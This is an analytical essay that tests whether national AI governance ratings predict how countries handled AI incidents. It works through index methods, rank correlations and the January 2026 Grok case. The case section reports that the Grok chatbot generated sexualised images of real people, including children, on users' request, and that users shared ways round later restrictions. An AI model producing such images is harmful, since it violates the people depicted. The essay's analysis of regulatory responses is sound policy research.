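# Do governance capacity ratings predict how well countries handle AI incidents?

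## What the ratings score and how a response can be judged

Several organisations rate how ready each country is to use or to govern artificial intelligence (AI), and rank countries by the result. Each rating, or index, combines dozens of measurements into a single number. Some measurements concern AI directly, such as whether a government has adopted an AI strategy. Others concern the country more generally, such as the number of fixed telephone lines per hundred inhabitants. Readers tend to take a high rank as evidence of governance capacity, meaning a state's ability to make rules on AI, enforce them and put things right when they fail.

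AI incidents test governance capacity because public bodies have to respond when, for example, a tool turns photographs of real people into sexual images or a welfare agency's software demands money from people who owe nothing. If a rating measures that capacity, highly rated countries should generally respond better than countries rated much lower.

The question has practical weight because people act on ranks. The economist Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, describes governments and international organisations that allocate budgets and design AI strategies by these scores. He warns that some "invest for the index": they publish a glossy strategy or open a showcase institution because it lifts the rank. Governments also advertise their places. Kazakhstan's AI ministry drew attention to a 60th place worldwide and a climb of 16 positions, according to The Diplomatic Insight's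 *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia's Leader in AI Readiness*. The Saudi state press agency announced that the kingdom had topped its region, as Arab News' *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services* (2025) relates. Egypt's 51st place, first in Africa, made a headline in Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. (The publisher corrected its scores a month later, which left Egypt 52nd and Kazakhstan 58th.)

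### Five ratings and what goes into them

All three governments were citing the Government AI Readiness Index, or Oxford index, which the consultancy Oxford Insights has published since 2017. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025), who wrote the latest edition, set themselves the question "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" They score 195 countries on 69 indicators, which they group into 14 dimensions and then into six pillars:

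- Policy Capacity covers a national vision for AI, the money behind it and international cooperation.
- Governance covers principles that protect rights, and the means of getting people to comply with them.
- AI Infrastructure covers computing power and data.
- Public Sector Adoption covers the government's own use of AI and its online services.
- Development and Diffusion covers the AI industry and the supply of skilled people.
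- Resilience covers how a government manages the social, economic and environmental strains of AI, and how it watches for new risks to safety and security.

Until 2025 the Oxford index measured only how ready a government was to use AI in public services. Iida and colleagues widened it partly because they think a government's role includes limiting the harm that AI does to individuals and society. It is therefore fair to test this edition against real harm, though only the Governance and Resilience scores are closely relevant. Ireland has the highest Governance score of all 195 countries, 94.57, but ranks 17th overall. The United States ranks first overall, despite scoring 82.5 on Governance, because it leads by a wide margin on infrastructure and industry. At the end of October 2026 Oxford Insights still listed the 2025 edition as its newest.

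The Global Index on Responsible AI, or Responsible AI index, is meant to assess whether governments are "governing AI in ways that protect rights" (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, 2026). The Global Center on AI Governance, based in South Africa, publishes the index with money from the Canadian and British governments, among others. A researcher in each of 135 countries answered up to 382 questions using public evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. The results fall under five equally weighted dimensions: Inclusion and Diversity, Ethics and Sustainability, Labour and Skills, Trust and Safety, and AI Use in Public Service.

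Adams and colleagues combine three kinds of evidence in every dimension. AI policy makes up 60% of the score and covers both frameworks (laws, regulations, strategies, guidelines and even drafts) and what the government has done to carry them out. A binding law scores higher than a voluntary guideline. Work by civil society groups makes up 10%, and the remaining 30% comes from other organisations' data on background conditions such as the rule of law, data protection and cybersecurity. Adams and colleagues then lower the scores of governments that have used AI in unacceptable ways. Norway has the highest score, 75.26 out of 100, and the average is about 35.

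The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* measures how smoothly an economy could adopt AI. It covers 174 countries as of 2023 under four headings: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The data come from eight institutions, and nearly all the indicators predate the current debate about AI. The regulation and ethics heading has two indicators, neither of which is specific to AI. One reflects opinions on how well the law adapts to digital businesses, and the other combines general measures of government effectiveness and citizens' voice. The IMF advises readers to treat the index as a rough guide to areas for improvement rather than as a ranking, since several indicators record perceptions.

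A group of Beijing institutes that includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation produces the AGILE Index. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) covers only 40 countries, with 43 indicators in four pillars: the level of AI development, the governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness. The index is based on the idea that governance should keep pace with development, so a country with a large AI industry needs more governance. China came first in 2025 and the United States second, partly because the US had repealed its main executive order on AI safety. The governance environment pillar takes account of documented AI incidents, so the score already contains some of what a tester would want it to predict.

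The oldest of the five ratings covers cybersecurity rather than AI specifically, but many AI-related harms involve leaked data. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, began the rating in 2015. The ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* measures countries' commitments in five areas: legal, technical, organisational, capacity development and cooperation. The ITU acknowledges that national contact points collected the data on their own countries. An expert group advised on the weights. The index groups countries into tiers instead of ranking them individually, with 46 in the top tier, 14 in the bottom one and 134 in between.

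The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2026), a group of mostly rich countries, released its own composite measure of national AI capabilities in February 2026. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) divides most ratings into those about developing and adopting AI, which include the Oxford and IMF indexes, and those about governance and responsibility, which include the Responsible AI index. On that division, the Responsible AI index should best predict how countries deal with harm. A country's rank can also vary a lot between ratings. The United States is first on the Oxford index and 27th on the Responsible AI index.

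### How dozens of measurements become one number

Telephone lines, laws and survey answers are measured in different units, so the makers of ratings usually convert each indicator to a common scale, often 0 to 100, before combining them. The IMF uses a scale of 0 to 1. It subtracts the lowest value in the sample from the country's value, then divides the result by the gap between the highest and lowest values, so the worst country gets 0 and the best gets 1. The makers then take a weighted average of the indicators.

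An invented example uses two countries and three indicators. Across the whole sample, the number of AI frameworks runs from 0 to 10, the regulator's staff from 1 to 21 per million inhabitants, and a survey score for civil service quality from 2 to 6.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| AI frameworks | 8, which becomes 80 | 3, which becomes 30 |
| Regulator's staff per million | 5, which becomes 20 | 17, which becomes 80 |
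| Survey mark | 4, which becomes 50 | 5, which becomes 75 |
| Score with equal weights | 50.0 | 61.7 |
| Score with weights of 60%, 10% and 30% | 65.0 | 48.5 |

Country B scores higher if the weights are equal, but country A scores much higher if most of the weight is on frameworks. The weights are a judgement about what matters, so the ranking depends on that judgement as much as on the facts about each country.

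The choice of weights strongly affects how Nigeria and South Africa rank on the Responsible AI index. Nigeria is 38th with 45.93 and South Africa is 77th with 29.68. Nigeria scores 51 on AI policy against South Africa's 11, but South Africa leads by 63 to 42 on background conditions such as the rule of law and data protection, and it also leads on civil society. If Adams and colleagues had given the three kinds of evidence equal weight, the two countries would have scored almost the same, at 40 and 39. Whether Nigeria has the greater capacity to deal with an incident therefore depends on whether one trusts its recent AI policies or South Africa's older institutions.

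Scaling also makes a country's score depend on the other countries in the sample, so a rise or fall between editions need not reflect anything its government did. If a new country with 41 regulatory staff per million joined the invented sample, the range for that indicator would double. Country B's 17 staff per million would then earn 40 points instead of 80, and its overall score with equal weights would fall from 61.7 to 48.3, even though its staffing had not changed.

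Averaging also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Each dimension of the Responsible AI index counts for 20 of the 100 points, and AI policy makes up 60% of each dimension, or 12 points. In Trust and Safety, four policy indicators share those 12 points, so access to redress and remedy can contribute at most three. AI literacy shares its 12 points with only two other indicators and can contribute four. A country that scores zero on redress could therefore more than make up the loss with a high score on AI literacy. This may be harmless for most purposes, but it is a serious limitation when judging how a state treats the victims of a faulty system.

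The 2024 Oxford index used plain averages to combine indicators into dimensions, dimensions into three pillars, and pillars into the total, according to *Data Critique*, a project page at the University of California, Los Angeles. The 2025 edition must work differently, because a plain average of its six pillar scores gives South Korea 80.5 and the Netherlands 79.9, yet the Netherlands ranks fourth and South Korea fifth. The gap and its effect are small, but countries at the top of the table are a point or less apart, so a difference of one or two places there carries almost no information.

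### What counts as an incident

The OECD's 2024 paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* supplies the most widely used vocabulary for AI harm. It defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so.

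A company that releases an image generator without safeguards creates a hazard. When someone uses it to make and circulate a sexual picture of a colleague, that is an incident. A government that deals with hazards early may have few incidents to respond to, so records of its responses will contain little evidence of that earlier work.

The phrase "directly or indirectly" in the definition is also useful because it covers harm that passes through other people. A faked recording of a politician harms an election only through the voters who believe it, and a wrong benefit decision harms a family through the debt collector. Some of the worst cases involved software that followed fixed rules and learned nothing from data, so a strict reader might not call it AI. It makes sense to include these automated decision systems because the person who receives the false demand cannot see what kind of program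 produced it, and the public body has the same duty to correct it either way.

### Five facts about a response

A government's response to an incident is what its public bodies do afterwards. Five facts about the response are easier to establish and check than an overall grade of good or bad, which mostly reflects the grader's sympathies.

Time to the first official act runs from the day the harm becomes public, or from the day officials learned of it if documents show they knew earlier. The earlier date is often more important, because a welfare agency may know for years from its staff or from tribunals that a system is producing false debts, yet count its response from the week newspapers found out.

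Government responses to an AI incident differ in legal force. A minister's condemnation binds nobody, and a regulator's letter asking for information may or may not be binding, depending on the law behind it. A formal investigation with the power to compel documents ranks higher, and binding orders, fines and court judgments rank above that. Response speed can be badly misleading if legal force is ignored, because a minister can post a statement within the hour.

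Whether the harm stopped is the hardest of the five to establish. The harm may end only in part, come back later, or continue under another name. It may also stop for reasons unrelated to the government's response. If a company disables a feature worldwide after one regulator threatens it, the harm also ends in countries whose authorities did nothing and deserve no credit.

Redress for victims means what the people harmed received, such as a correction, the deletion of an image, an apology, repayment or compensation. It also covers how many of them received it and how long they waited. A compensation scheme that pays a tenth of its claimants after five years provides less redress than one that pays all of them after one year, even if ministers announced both equally soon after the scandal broke.

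Later rule changes include new laws, new powers for a regulator, and the end of a practice within the administration. They can take years, so any judgment of the response to a recent incident must stay provisional on this point. They are also the part of a response most likely to appear in the next edition of a rating, because the ratings count frameworks.

Speed is the easiest of these to measure, but it is a poor measure on its own. For example, an online service might start to produce sexual pictures of real people. One country orders its internet providers to block the whole service after two days. Many users get round the block with VPNs, people who used the service lawfully lose access, and the block lapses two weeks later with no finding against the company. In a second country, the regulator takes five weeks to obtain the company's records, identify the function that makes the pictures,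 and order the company to remove it and delete the pictures. The second response does more for the people in the pictures, although it comes 33 days later.

Delay can still do harm. Pictures spread during the five weeks, and an urgent temporary order followed by a proper investigation would be better than either country's response. How much speed matters also depends on the harm. Two days before a vote, a response to a faked recording is useful only if it comes within hours, while a benefits agency that has stopped collecting disputed debts can take some months to recalculate them correctly. And some governments act fast because no court or parliament can hold them up, and few people would want a rating to reward that.

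It is better to compare countries on each of the five facts separately and see whether the results agree. Adding the facts into a response score would be a mistake, because the score would need weights and would give the outcome measure the same problem that the ratings have.

### The conditions of a fair test

Predictive validity is how well a score given before an event matches the outcome measured after it. An entrance exam has it if students with high marks go on to do well. The exam must be marked before the degree results come out. It is easy to break this rule with countries by rating them after seeing how they handled an incident.

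The score must predate the incident. Governments often legislate after a scandal, and the new law earns them points in the next edition. Comparing that later score with the scandal would make the country look better prepared than it was. The relevant date is when evidence collection closed, not the date on the cover. The Responsible AI index of 2026 contains nothing on national policy from after September 2025, so it can be used for an incident in January 2026. No edition of any of the AI ratings is old enough for harm that began before 2017. Successive editions also can't be treated as the same instrument, because Oxford Insights changed its question in 2025 and Adams and colleagues rebuilt their dimensions between 2024 and 2026.

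The comparison also needs the same kind of incident to occur in countries with different scores. If a faked recording disrupts an election in one country and a data leak exposes patients in another, the responses may differ because the incidents are different. If every country in the comparison ranks in the top twenty, the scores hardly differ and can't explain much. The best natural experiments occur when one product does the same harm in many countries within days, because the company, technology and timing are the same while the governments differ.

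A country's response has to be judged separately from its exposure, meaning how much people there encounter the risky technology. If one country has 40 million users of a chatbot and 4,000 complaints about it, and another has 2 million users and 300 complaints, the first has about 13 times as many complaints but fewer per million users (100 against 150). A measure of the response would track what happened to the complaints, such as how many led to a deletion or an order, which neither the count nor the rate shows. Open countries with a free press also record more of their failures, a distortion known as detection bias.

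A country's exposure to AI risk can affect its AGILE Index score. Zeng and colleagues found that richer countries averaged 58 on governance instruments, against 38 for poorer ones. On the governance environment, however, the poorer countries scored slightly higher, at 72 against 71, which Zeng and colleagues attribute partly to the poorer group's lower exposure to AI risk. A country can therefore gain points on that measure because it has little AI that could go wrong. Testing such a score against incident numbers would be partly circular, as would testing the Responsible AI index to the extent that it lowers governments' scores for documented misuse.

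In almost every comparison, wealth is the alternative explanation for a link between ratings and good responses. Zeng and colleagues found that scores across their 40 countries generally rise with income per head, with exceptions in both directions. Rich states can also afford regulators, courts and compensation schemes. A rating could therefore match good responses closely and still predict them no better than national income does. It is worth using as a predictor only if it does better than income.

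### Measuring the match

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together. The common measure, Pearson's r, runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the pairs lie exactly on a rising line, at −1 they lie exactly on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for. Levy Yeyati calls an r of 0.4, which corresponds to about 16% of the variation, modest but statistically meaningful in samples of 50 to 100 countries. He found an r of 0.93 between the Oxford and IMF indexes, which makes them nearly redundant, and much weaker correlations between most other pairs.

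Pearson's coefficient suits responses badly. If four governments act within ten days and a fifth takes 900, the fifth nearly determines the result by itself. And facts such as legal force have an order but no natural unit, since nobody can say how many times stronger an order is than a letter. Spearman's rank correlation gets round both problems because it uses only the order. One ranks the countries by rating, ranks them again by response, and takes the difference between the two ranks for each country. With d for that difference, n for the number of countries and Σ for "add up over all countries", the coefficient is

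1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Squaring the differences stops positive and negative ones from cancelling out, and makes one large disagreement count for more than several small ones. The rest of the fraction is there to keep the result between −1 and 1. Here is a calculation for five invented countries:

| Country | Rank by rating | Rank by response | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
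| W | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Z | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squares add up to 4. Six times 4 is 24, and n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24, or 120, so the coefficient is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Had the two orders matched perfectly, the squares would have added up to 0 and the coefficient would be 1. Had one order been the exact reverse of the other, they would have come to 40, and the coefficient to −1. (When countries tie, the short formula is no longer exact, and the usual practice is to give tied countries their average rank and compute Pearson's coefficient on the ranks.)

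With five countries, a rank correlation of 0.8 or more would occur by chance one time in fifteen, because eight of the 120 possible orders produce it. Most incidents lead to a well-documented response in only a handful of countries, so the coefficient from a single incident, whether strong or weak, is little evidence of how well a rating predicts responses. Consistent results across several incidents of the same kind would be much stronger evidence.

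One can also use the formula to check the role of wealth by replacing the rating with national income, recalculating for the same countries, and seeing which coefficient is larger. It is just as useful to apply the formula separately to each of the five facts. A country that earned its score by writing frameworks will probably write another one after a scandal, so a rating might predict new rules rather well without predicting at all whether the victims got their money back.

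## Sexual images made by Grok, January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and built into X, the social media platform that Musk also controls. In the last weeks of 2025, X users found that they could tell Grok in a few words to undress a real person in a photograph and have the result posted publicly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes pictures of children undressed, put into sexual positions and sometimes shown being hurt, and cites an estimate by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate of at least 23,000 child abuse images.

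Most people learned of the images on 3 January 2026, when Reuters reported a "flood of nearly nude images of real people". *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) lists the official reactions up to 16 January. Some authorities knew before the public did, since Australia's online safety regulator had been receiving complaints since late 2025 and two French members of parliament went to prosecutors on 2 January.

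This is about as close to a natural experiment as AI incidents get, though two things weaken the comparison slightly. X has more users in some countries than in others, so some governments had far more victims to answer to. X also changed Grok while the authorities were still deciding what to do, and the changes applied in every country, including those whose officials had done nothing. It limited image editing to paying subscribers on 9 January, according to The Markup's *California investigates Elon Musk’s AI company after avalanche of complaints* (2026), and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis.

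### The first two weeks

The table lists the first official acts in date order, with each country's rank on the 2025 Oxford index and the 2026 Responsible AI index.

| January 2026 | Where | Official act | Oxford rank | Responsible AI rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | France | Paris prosecutors add the Grok complaints to an existing investigation of X | 2 | 4 |
| 2 or 3 | India | The IT ministry sends X a notice demanding a report on what it has done to comply | 27 | 46 |
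| 5 | United Kingdom | Ofcom, the online safety regulator, gives X until 9 January to explain itself, then opens a formal investigation on 12 January | 3 | 7 |
| 8 | European Union | The European Commission orders X to keep all its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026 | – | – |
| 10 | Indonesia | The government blocks Grok, the first to do so | 46 | 53 |
| 11 | Malaysia | The communications regulator restricts access to Grok, and on 13 January the authorities announce legal action | 38 | 54 |
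| 14 | United States | California's attorney general opens an investigation; no federal regulator acts by 16 January | 1 | 27 |
| 15 | Canada | The privacy commissioner widens an investigation of X to include xAI | 12 | 25 |
| Mid-month | Philippines | The government blocks Grok | 43 | – |
| No dated act by 16 January | Australia | The online safety regulator assesses complaints and says it is investigating | 9 | 23 |
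| No act of its own by 16 January | Ireland | The media regulator works through the European Commission | 17 | 3 |
| No act by 16 January | Brazil | A consumer group and a member of congress ask the authorities to suspend Grok | 22 | 11 |

Ofcom (2026) confirms the British dates. French prosecutors said they had added the complaints to the case already open against X (quoted in itmania.hu, *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*). The European order also extended an earlier one, and a Commission spokesperson said at the time that it did not amount to a new investigation.

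Both ratings pass the timing test because their evidence predates the incident. However, the Responsible AI index was not published until 8 July 2026 (Financial Nigeria, *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*).

Oxford Insights' January 2026 correction to its Government AI Readiness Index suggests that small gaps between countries should not be taken too seriously. In December 2025 the Philippines ranked 49th, behind Malaysia at 37th and Indonesia at 42nd (Cruz, 2025, *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index*). The corrected ranks, reprinted in the conference volume *ISC Proceedings 21.4*, put the Philippines 43rd and Indonesia 46th. The Philippines' Governance score rose from 70.84 to 83.34 in a month, though its institutions presumably changed little in that time.

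### Do the ranks match the speed?

A formal act here means that a public body opened a legal procedure or made a demand of the company under its powers. Seven countries have one with a firm date by 16 January: France, India, the United Kingdom, Indonesia, Malaysia, the United States (through California) and Canada. The speed ranking uses the date of each country's act, with India on 3 January, because counting days from any common starting day would give the same order. In the table, d is again the difference between a country's rank on the rating and its rank by speed.

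| Country | Rank by speed | Rank by Oxford | d | d² | Rank by Responsible AI | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 | 1 | −5 | 25 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| France | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Canada | 7 | 4 | −3 | 9 | 3 | −4 | 16 |
| India | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Malaysia | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Indonesia | 4 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
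| Sum | | | | 54 | | | 38 |

For seven countries, n(n² − 1) is 7 × 48 = 336. The Oxford coefficient is 1 − (6 × 54)/336 = 0.04, which is almost no relation. The Responsible AI coefficient is 1 − (6 × 38)/336 = 0.32, a weak tendency for better-rated countries to act sooner.

The countries can also be ranked by their first act restricting the service. By 16 January, only Indonesia and Malaysia among the seven had cut off access to Grok. The other five had restricted nothing, so they share places three to seven and each gets the average rank, 5. With so many ties, we need to calculate Pearson's coefficient on the ranks. This involves subtracting 4, the average rank among seven countries, from each country's two ranks and multiplying the results.

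| Country | Oxford rank minus 4 | Restriction rank minus 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| France | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| United Kingdom | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Canada | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| India | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Malaysia | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Indonesia | 3 | −3 | −9 |
| Sum | | | −18 |

The squared values in the Oxford column add up to 28 and those in the restriction column to 18. Dividing −18 by the square root of 28 × 18, about 22.4, gives a correlation of −0.80. The same steps with the Responsible AI ranks give −0.76. On this measure, worse ratings were strongly associated with faster responses.

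For the same seven countries over the same fortnight, the relation ranges from weakly positive to strongly negative, depending on which act counts as the response. Smaller choices matter too. Ofcom's demand of 5 January set a deadline, but the British response arguably began only with the formal investigation a week later. Counting California's response as that of the United States favours a country whose federal regulators did nothing. Dropping Australia, Ireland and Brazil favours ratings that placed them high, since a country with no act to date has, in a sense, the slowest response.

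| Choice | Oxford | Responsible AI |
|---|---|---|
| Seven countries, first formal act | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| The same, with the UK dated from 12 January | −0.21 | 0.00 |
| The same, with the US placed last for want of a federal act | −0.07 | 0.36 |
| Ten countries, with Australia, Ireland and Brazil tied for last | 0.04 | −0.19 |
| The same ten, with Ireland credited with the Commission's order of 8 January | 0.05 | 0.19 |
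| Seven countries, first restriction | −0.80 | −0.76 |
| Ten countries, first restriction | −0.70 | −0.68 |

The Responsible AI figure changes from −0.19 to 0.19 depending on whether Ireland, which ranks third in the world on that index, gets credit for what EU officials did. This is hard to settle because both ratings credit EU law to every member state. Malaysia's date is also uncertain. Its authorities sent notices to X and xAI before the block, and if they did so before 5 January, the coefficients in the first row fall to −0.04 and 0.11.

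None of the coefficients for the first formal act is strong statistical evidence. With seven countries, a coefficient has to reach about 0.79, positive or negative, for the probability of getting one that large by chance to fall below 5%. The coefficient of −0.80 for blocks looks stronger. It is the lowest value that two blocks among seven countries can produce, and it would occur one time in 42 if the blocks had fallen on countries at random. But Indonesia and Malaysia are neighbours with similar attitudes to sexual content online, and Malaysia acted a day after Indonesia, so they are close to being a single observation. Adding the Philippines, which is possible only in the Oxford comparison, moves the coefficient from −0.80 to −0.85 but adds a third country from the same region.

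Income per head doesn't usefully predict how quickly countries responded either. From richest to poorest, the countries are the United States, Britain and Canada (which are close together), France, Malaysia, Indonesia and India. The rank correlation between income and how quickly they took their first formal act is −0.43, or −0.57 if Canada counts as richer than Britain. If anything, richer countries were slower, mostly because India acted early and the United States and Canada acted late.

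### From January to December

Speed is only one of the five facts that make up a response, and over eleven months the others look quite different.

The harm decreased but did not stop. Ofcom welcomed X's announcement of new limits on 15 January but kept its investigation open. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June the magazine Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok.com, the chatbot's own site. The pictures showed celebrities and an American elected official, and people were openly sharing instructions for getting round the January restrictions. X's announcement had concerned the Grok account on X, so anyone who judged the response by that announcement would have missed the harm that continued on Grok.com.

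The Philippines restored access within about a week, Malaysia after 12 days (on 23 January) and Indonesia after 22 days (on 1 February). All three did so after the company promised changes, and Indonesia reserved the right to block the service again if it found more violations.

France took its case furthest. Police and Europol, the EU's law enforcement agency, searched X's Paris office on 3 February, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). The investigation covered the deepfakes, Holocaust denial by Grok and the promotion of far-right posts. Musk ignored a summons for questioning on 20 April. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that in early May prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and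 three companies under formal investigation. If they fail to appear, the judges can issue warrants.

In Britain, Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information in the week after it opened its investigation. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of regulation, Ofcom staff audited X with test accounts in February and March, and on 14 October Ofcom decided to narrow the investigation. Investigators had found that accounts with no proof of age could in some circumstances open pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. X fixed this at once, so Ofcom dropped its work on the duties to protect children from such material and kept the part about illegal content, which covers the Grok images (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). More than nine months after its first request, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, the step at which it tells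 a company that it appears to have broken the law. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

On 3 February, the British data protection regulator opened its own investigation into whether X and xAI had used people's personal data lawfully. Ireland's data protection commission, which supervises X for the whole EU because the company's European base is in Dublin, followed later that month. In Brazil, the data protection authority, the consumer protection office and federal prosecutors jointly told X in the second half of January to stop Grok from making such images. A table that stops on 16 January would show no action by any of these authorities, while one drawn up in March would include them all.

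The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January, and it had produced no outcome when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. The Commission's only earlier fine under its digital content rules was also against X, for €120 million. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the investigation leading to that fine took two years. At that pace, a decision on Grok would come in early 2028.

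In the United States, action came from the states. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a letter on 16 January demanding that it stop at once. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) says the company's practices broke the state's civil laws. A month later his office was still investigating and was setting up an AI unit, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which by then owned both X and xAI. The Virginia complaint, as described in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), alleges that Musk and his colleagues removed standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product. The courts have not yet tested these allegations.

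No regulator's action has yet brought compensation to a victim in any of the cases above. A class action filed in a federal court in California on 23 January accuses xAI of profiting from an appetite for humiliating images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). The Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* instead presents Virginia's case as a claim on behalf of millions of Virginians with X accounts, whom the company allegedly misled about the safety of their data and images. SpaceX seems to expect to pay something, since Clubic reports that its stock market filing put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million.

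Rules changed faster than cases progressed. On 6 February it became a crime in Britain to create such an image or ask for one. Previously, only sharing one or threatening to share it was a crime. Parliament had prepared that law before the scandal, so it's a poor measure of the response. In September Ofcom (2026) told platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Canada's government had already introduced a bill to make sharing sexual deepfakes without consent a crime, and its AI minister pointed to it in January. The EU's ban on "nudification" tools, which are AI systems that undress people in pictures, took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed the ban, because it had not yet enforced its existing law.

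### Fast blocks and slow cases

A defender of the ratings could answer the figure of −0.80 by arguing that a quick block is no evidence of governance capacity, because blocking a website is easy for a government that faces few checks on censorship. Malaysia's regulator relied on a 1998 law whose section 233 forbids "grossly offensive" content as well as obscene content. A state that can block a deepfake tool overnight under that wording could do the same to a satirical site. If a rating marked Indonesia and Malaysia down for such powers, their speed in January would result from the same weakness that lowered their scores.

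In Britain, only a court can order a block. Ofcom has to show the court that a company is committing a serious and continuing breach, and the court may act only if blocking is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm. In its February update, Ofcom (2026) called this a high bar and said it was unlikely to apply for blocks routinely because of the effect on freedom of expression. It also warned that investigations take months, since a decision that skips steps may not survive an appeal.

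The Southeast Asian blocks were less crude than this suggests. The Malaysian regulator called its restriction preventive and proportionate, said it would last until effective safeguards were in place, and invited the companies to demonstrate compliance. Two days later the authorities also announced legal action. Indonesia called the images a violation of human rights and summoned X's executives. All three governments blocked Grok but not X, where people discuss politics, and they lifted the blocks after receiving promises from the company. Both decisions would be surprising if the governments had been looking for a pretext for censorship.

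I find it hard to credit the blocks with much protection, though.

Indonesia blocked Grok four days before X changed it worldwide, and Malaysia did so three days before. By the time of the blocks, the images had been spreading for weeks, and blocking the chatbot does nothing about pictures already posted on X. A stronger argument for the blocks is that they helped to force the change, but this can't be established from the dates. Between 9 and 14 January, X faced Ofcom's deadline, threats or blocks from three governments, a formal British investigation and a Californian one. Any of these, or all of them together, might have led the company to act.

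The British choice has its own drawback. Ofcom could have asked a court for a quick, temporary order under the Online Safety Act and did not. Perhaps X's change on 14 January removed the grounds for one. But the deepfakes that Wired found in June were on a site that Ofcom could not pursue for creating them, and the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia had at least covered that site. Malaysia combined a temporary restriction with a legal case, though its regulator did not need a judge's approval to impose the restriction.

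### What let each authority act

Almost none of the government actions in January relied on a law about AI, so a country could have taken most of them without an AI strategy. India used its Information Technology Act of 2000 and its 2021 rules for online platforms. Malaysia used its communications law, Canada its privacy law, and France a criminal offence that carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine. The British and European authorities used laws on online platforms. California came closest to using an AI law, with a deepfake pornography statute that had been in force for two weeks when Bonta opened the investigation.

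Already having an open investigation helped authorities a great deal. French prosecutors could act on the day the complaint arrived because they were already investigating X for other reasons. Canada's commissioner widened an existing case, and the Commission extended an order from the year before. Having a case open is partly luck, and no rating would capture it. It also reflects years of spending on people who know how a platform works and have the authority to demand its documents.

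Specialised regulators started quickly but then ran into limits. Ofcom contacted X two days after the Reuters report, but the Act covers chatbots only if they search the web, can produce pornography, or let users share content with each other. Pictures that people make privately in the standalone Grok app mostly fall outside the rules on illegal content, so Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate xAI for the creation of illegal images there. Australia, which also has an online safety regulator, was among the first to receive complaints. By mid-January, its regulator was still assessing the reports about adults and had found that the cases involving possible child exploitation did not meet the legal threshold.

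European law already required the largest platforms to identify the risks their services create and reduce them before harm occurs. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual reports under this duty and that none listed Grok as a risk, even though X had built it into the platform. One report classed the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. France and Ireland both get credit in the ratings for belonging to a system with these rules, but the rules failed because nobody made X include Grok in the reports. The Responsible AI index finds, according to Financial Nigeria's summary, that enforcement is not keeping up with the number of laws and strategies.

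Countries also differed in their leverage over X. Indonesia and Malaysia could cut off X's access to their users and lose little themselves. Ireland had more to lose because it hosts X's European operation. On 8 January its communications minister said that users, not X, were responsible for the images, which the Irish Examiner called a break with his government colleagues. The EU can withhold a far bigger market, but it faces pressure from the US government. On 24 September the US Justice Department applied to support X in its court challenge to the €120 million fine, Cook and Chan report. That fine concerned the platform's blue checkmarks, not Grok, but the same officials will have to decide the Grok case under the same pressure. The US, which ranks first in the Oxford index, was therefore backing X against the regulator with the widest powers over it, while US states were preparing to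 sue.

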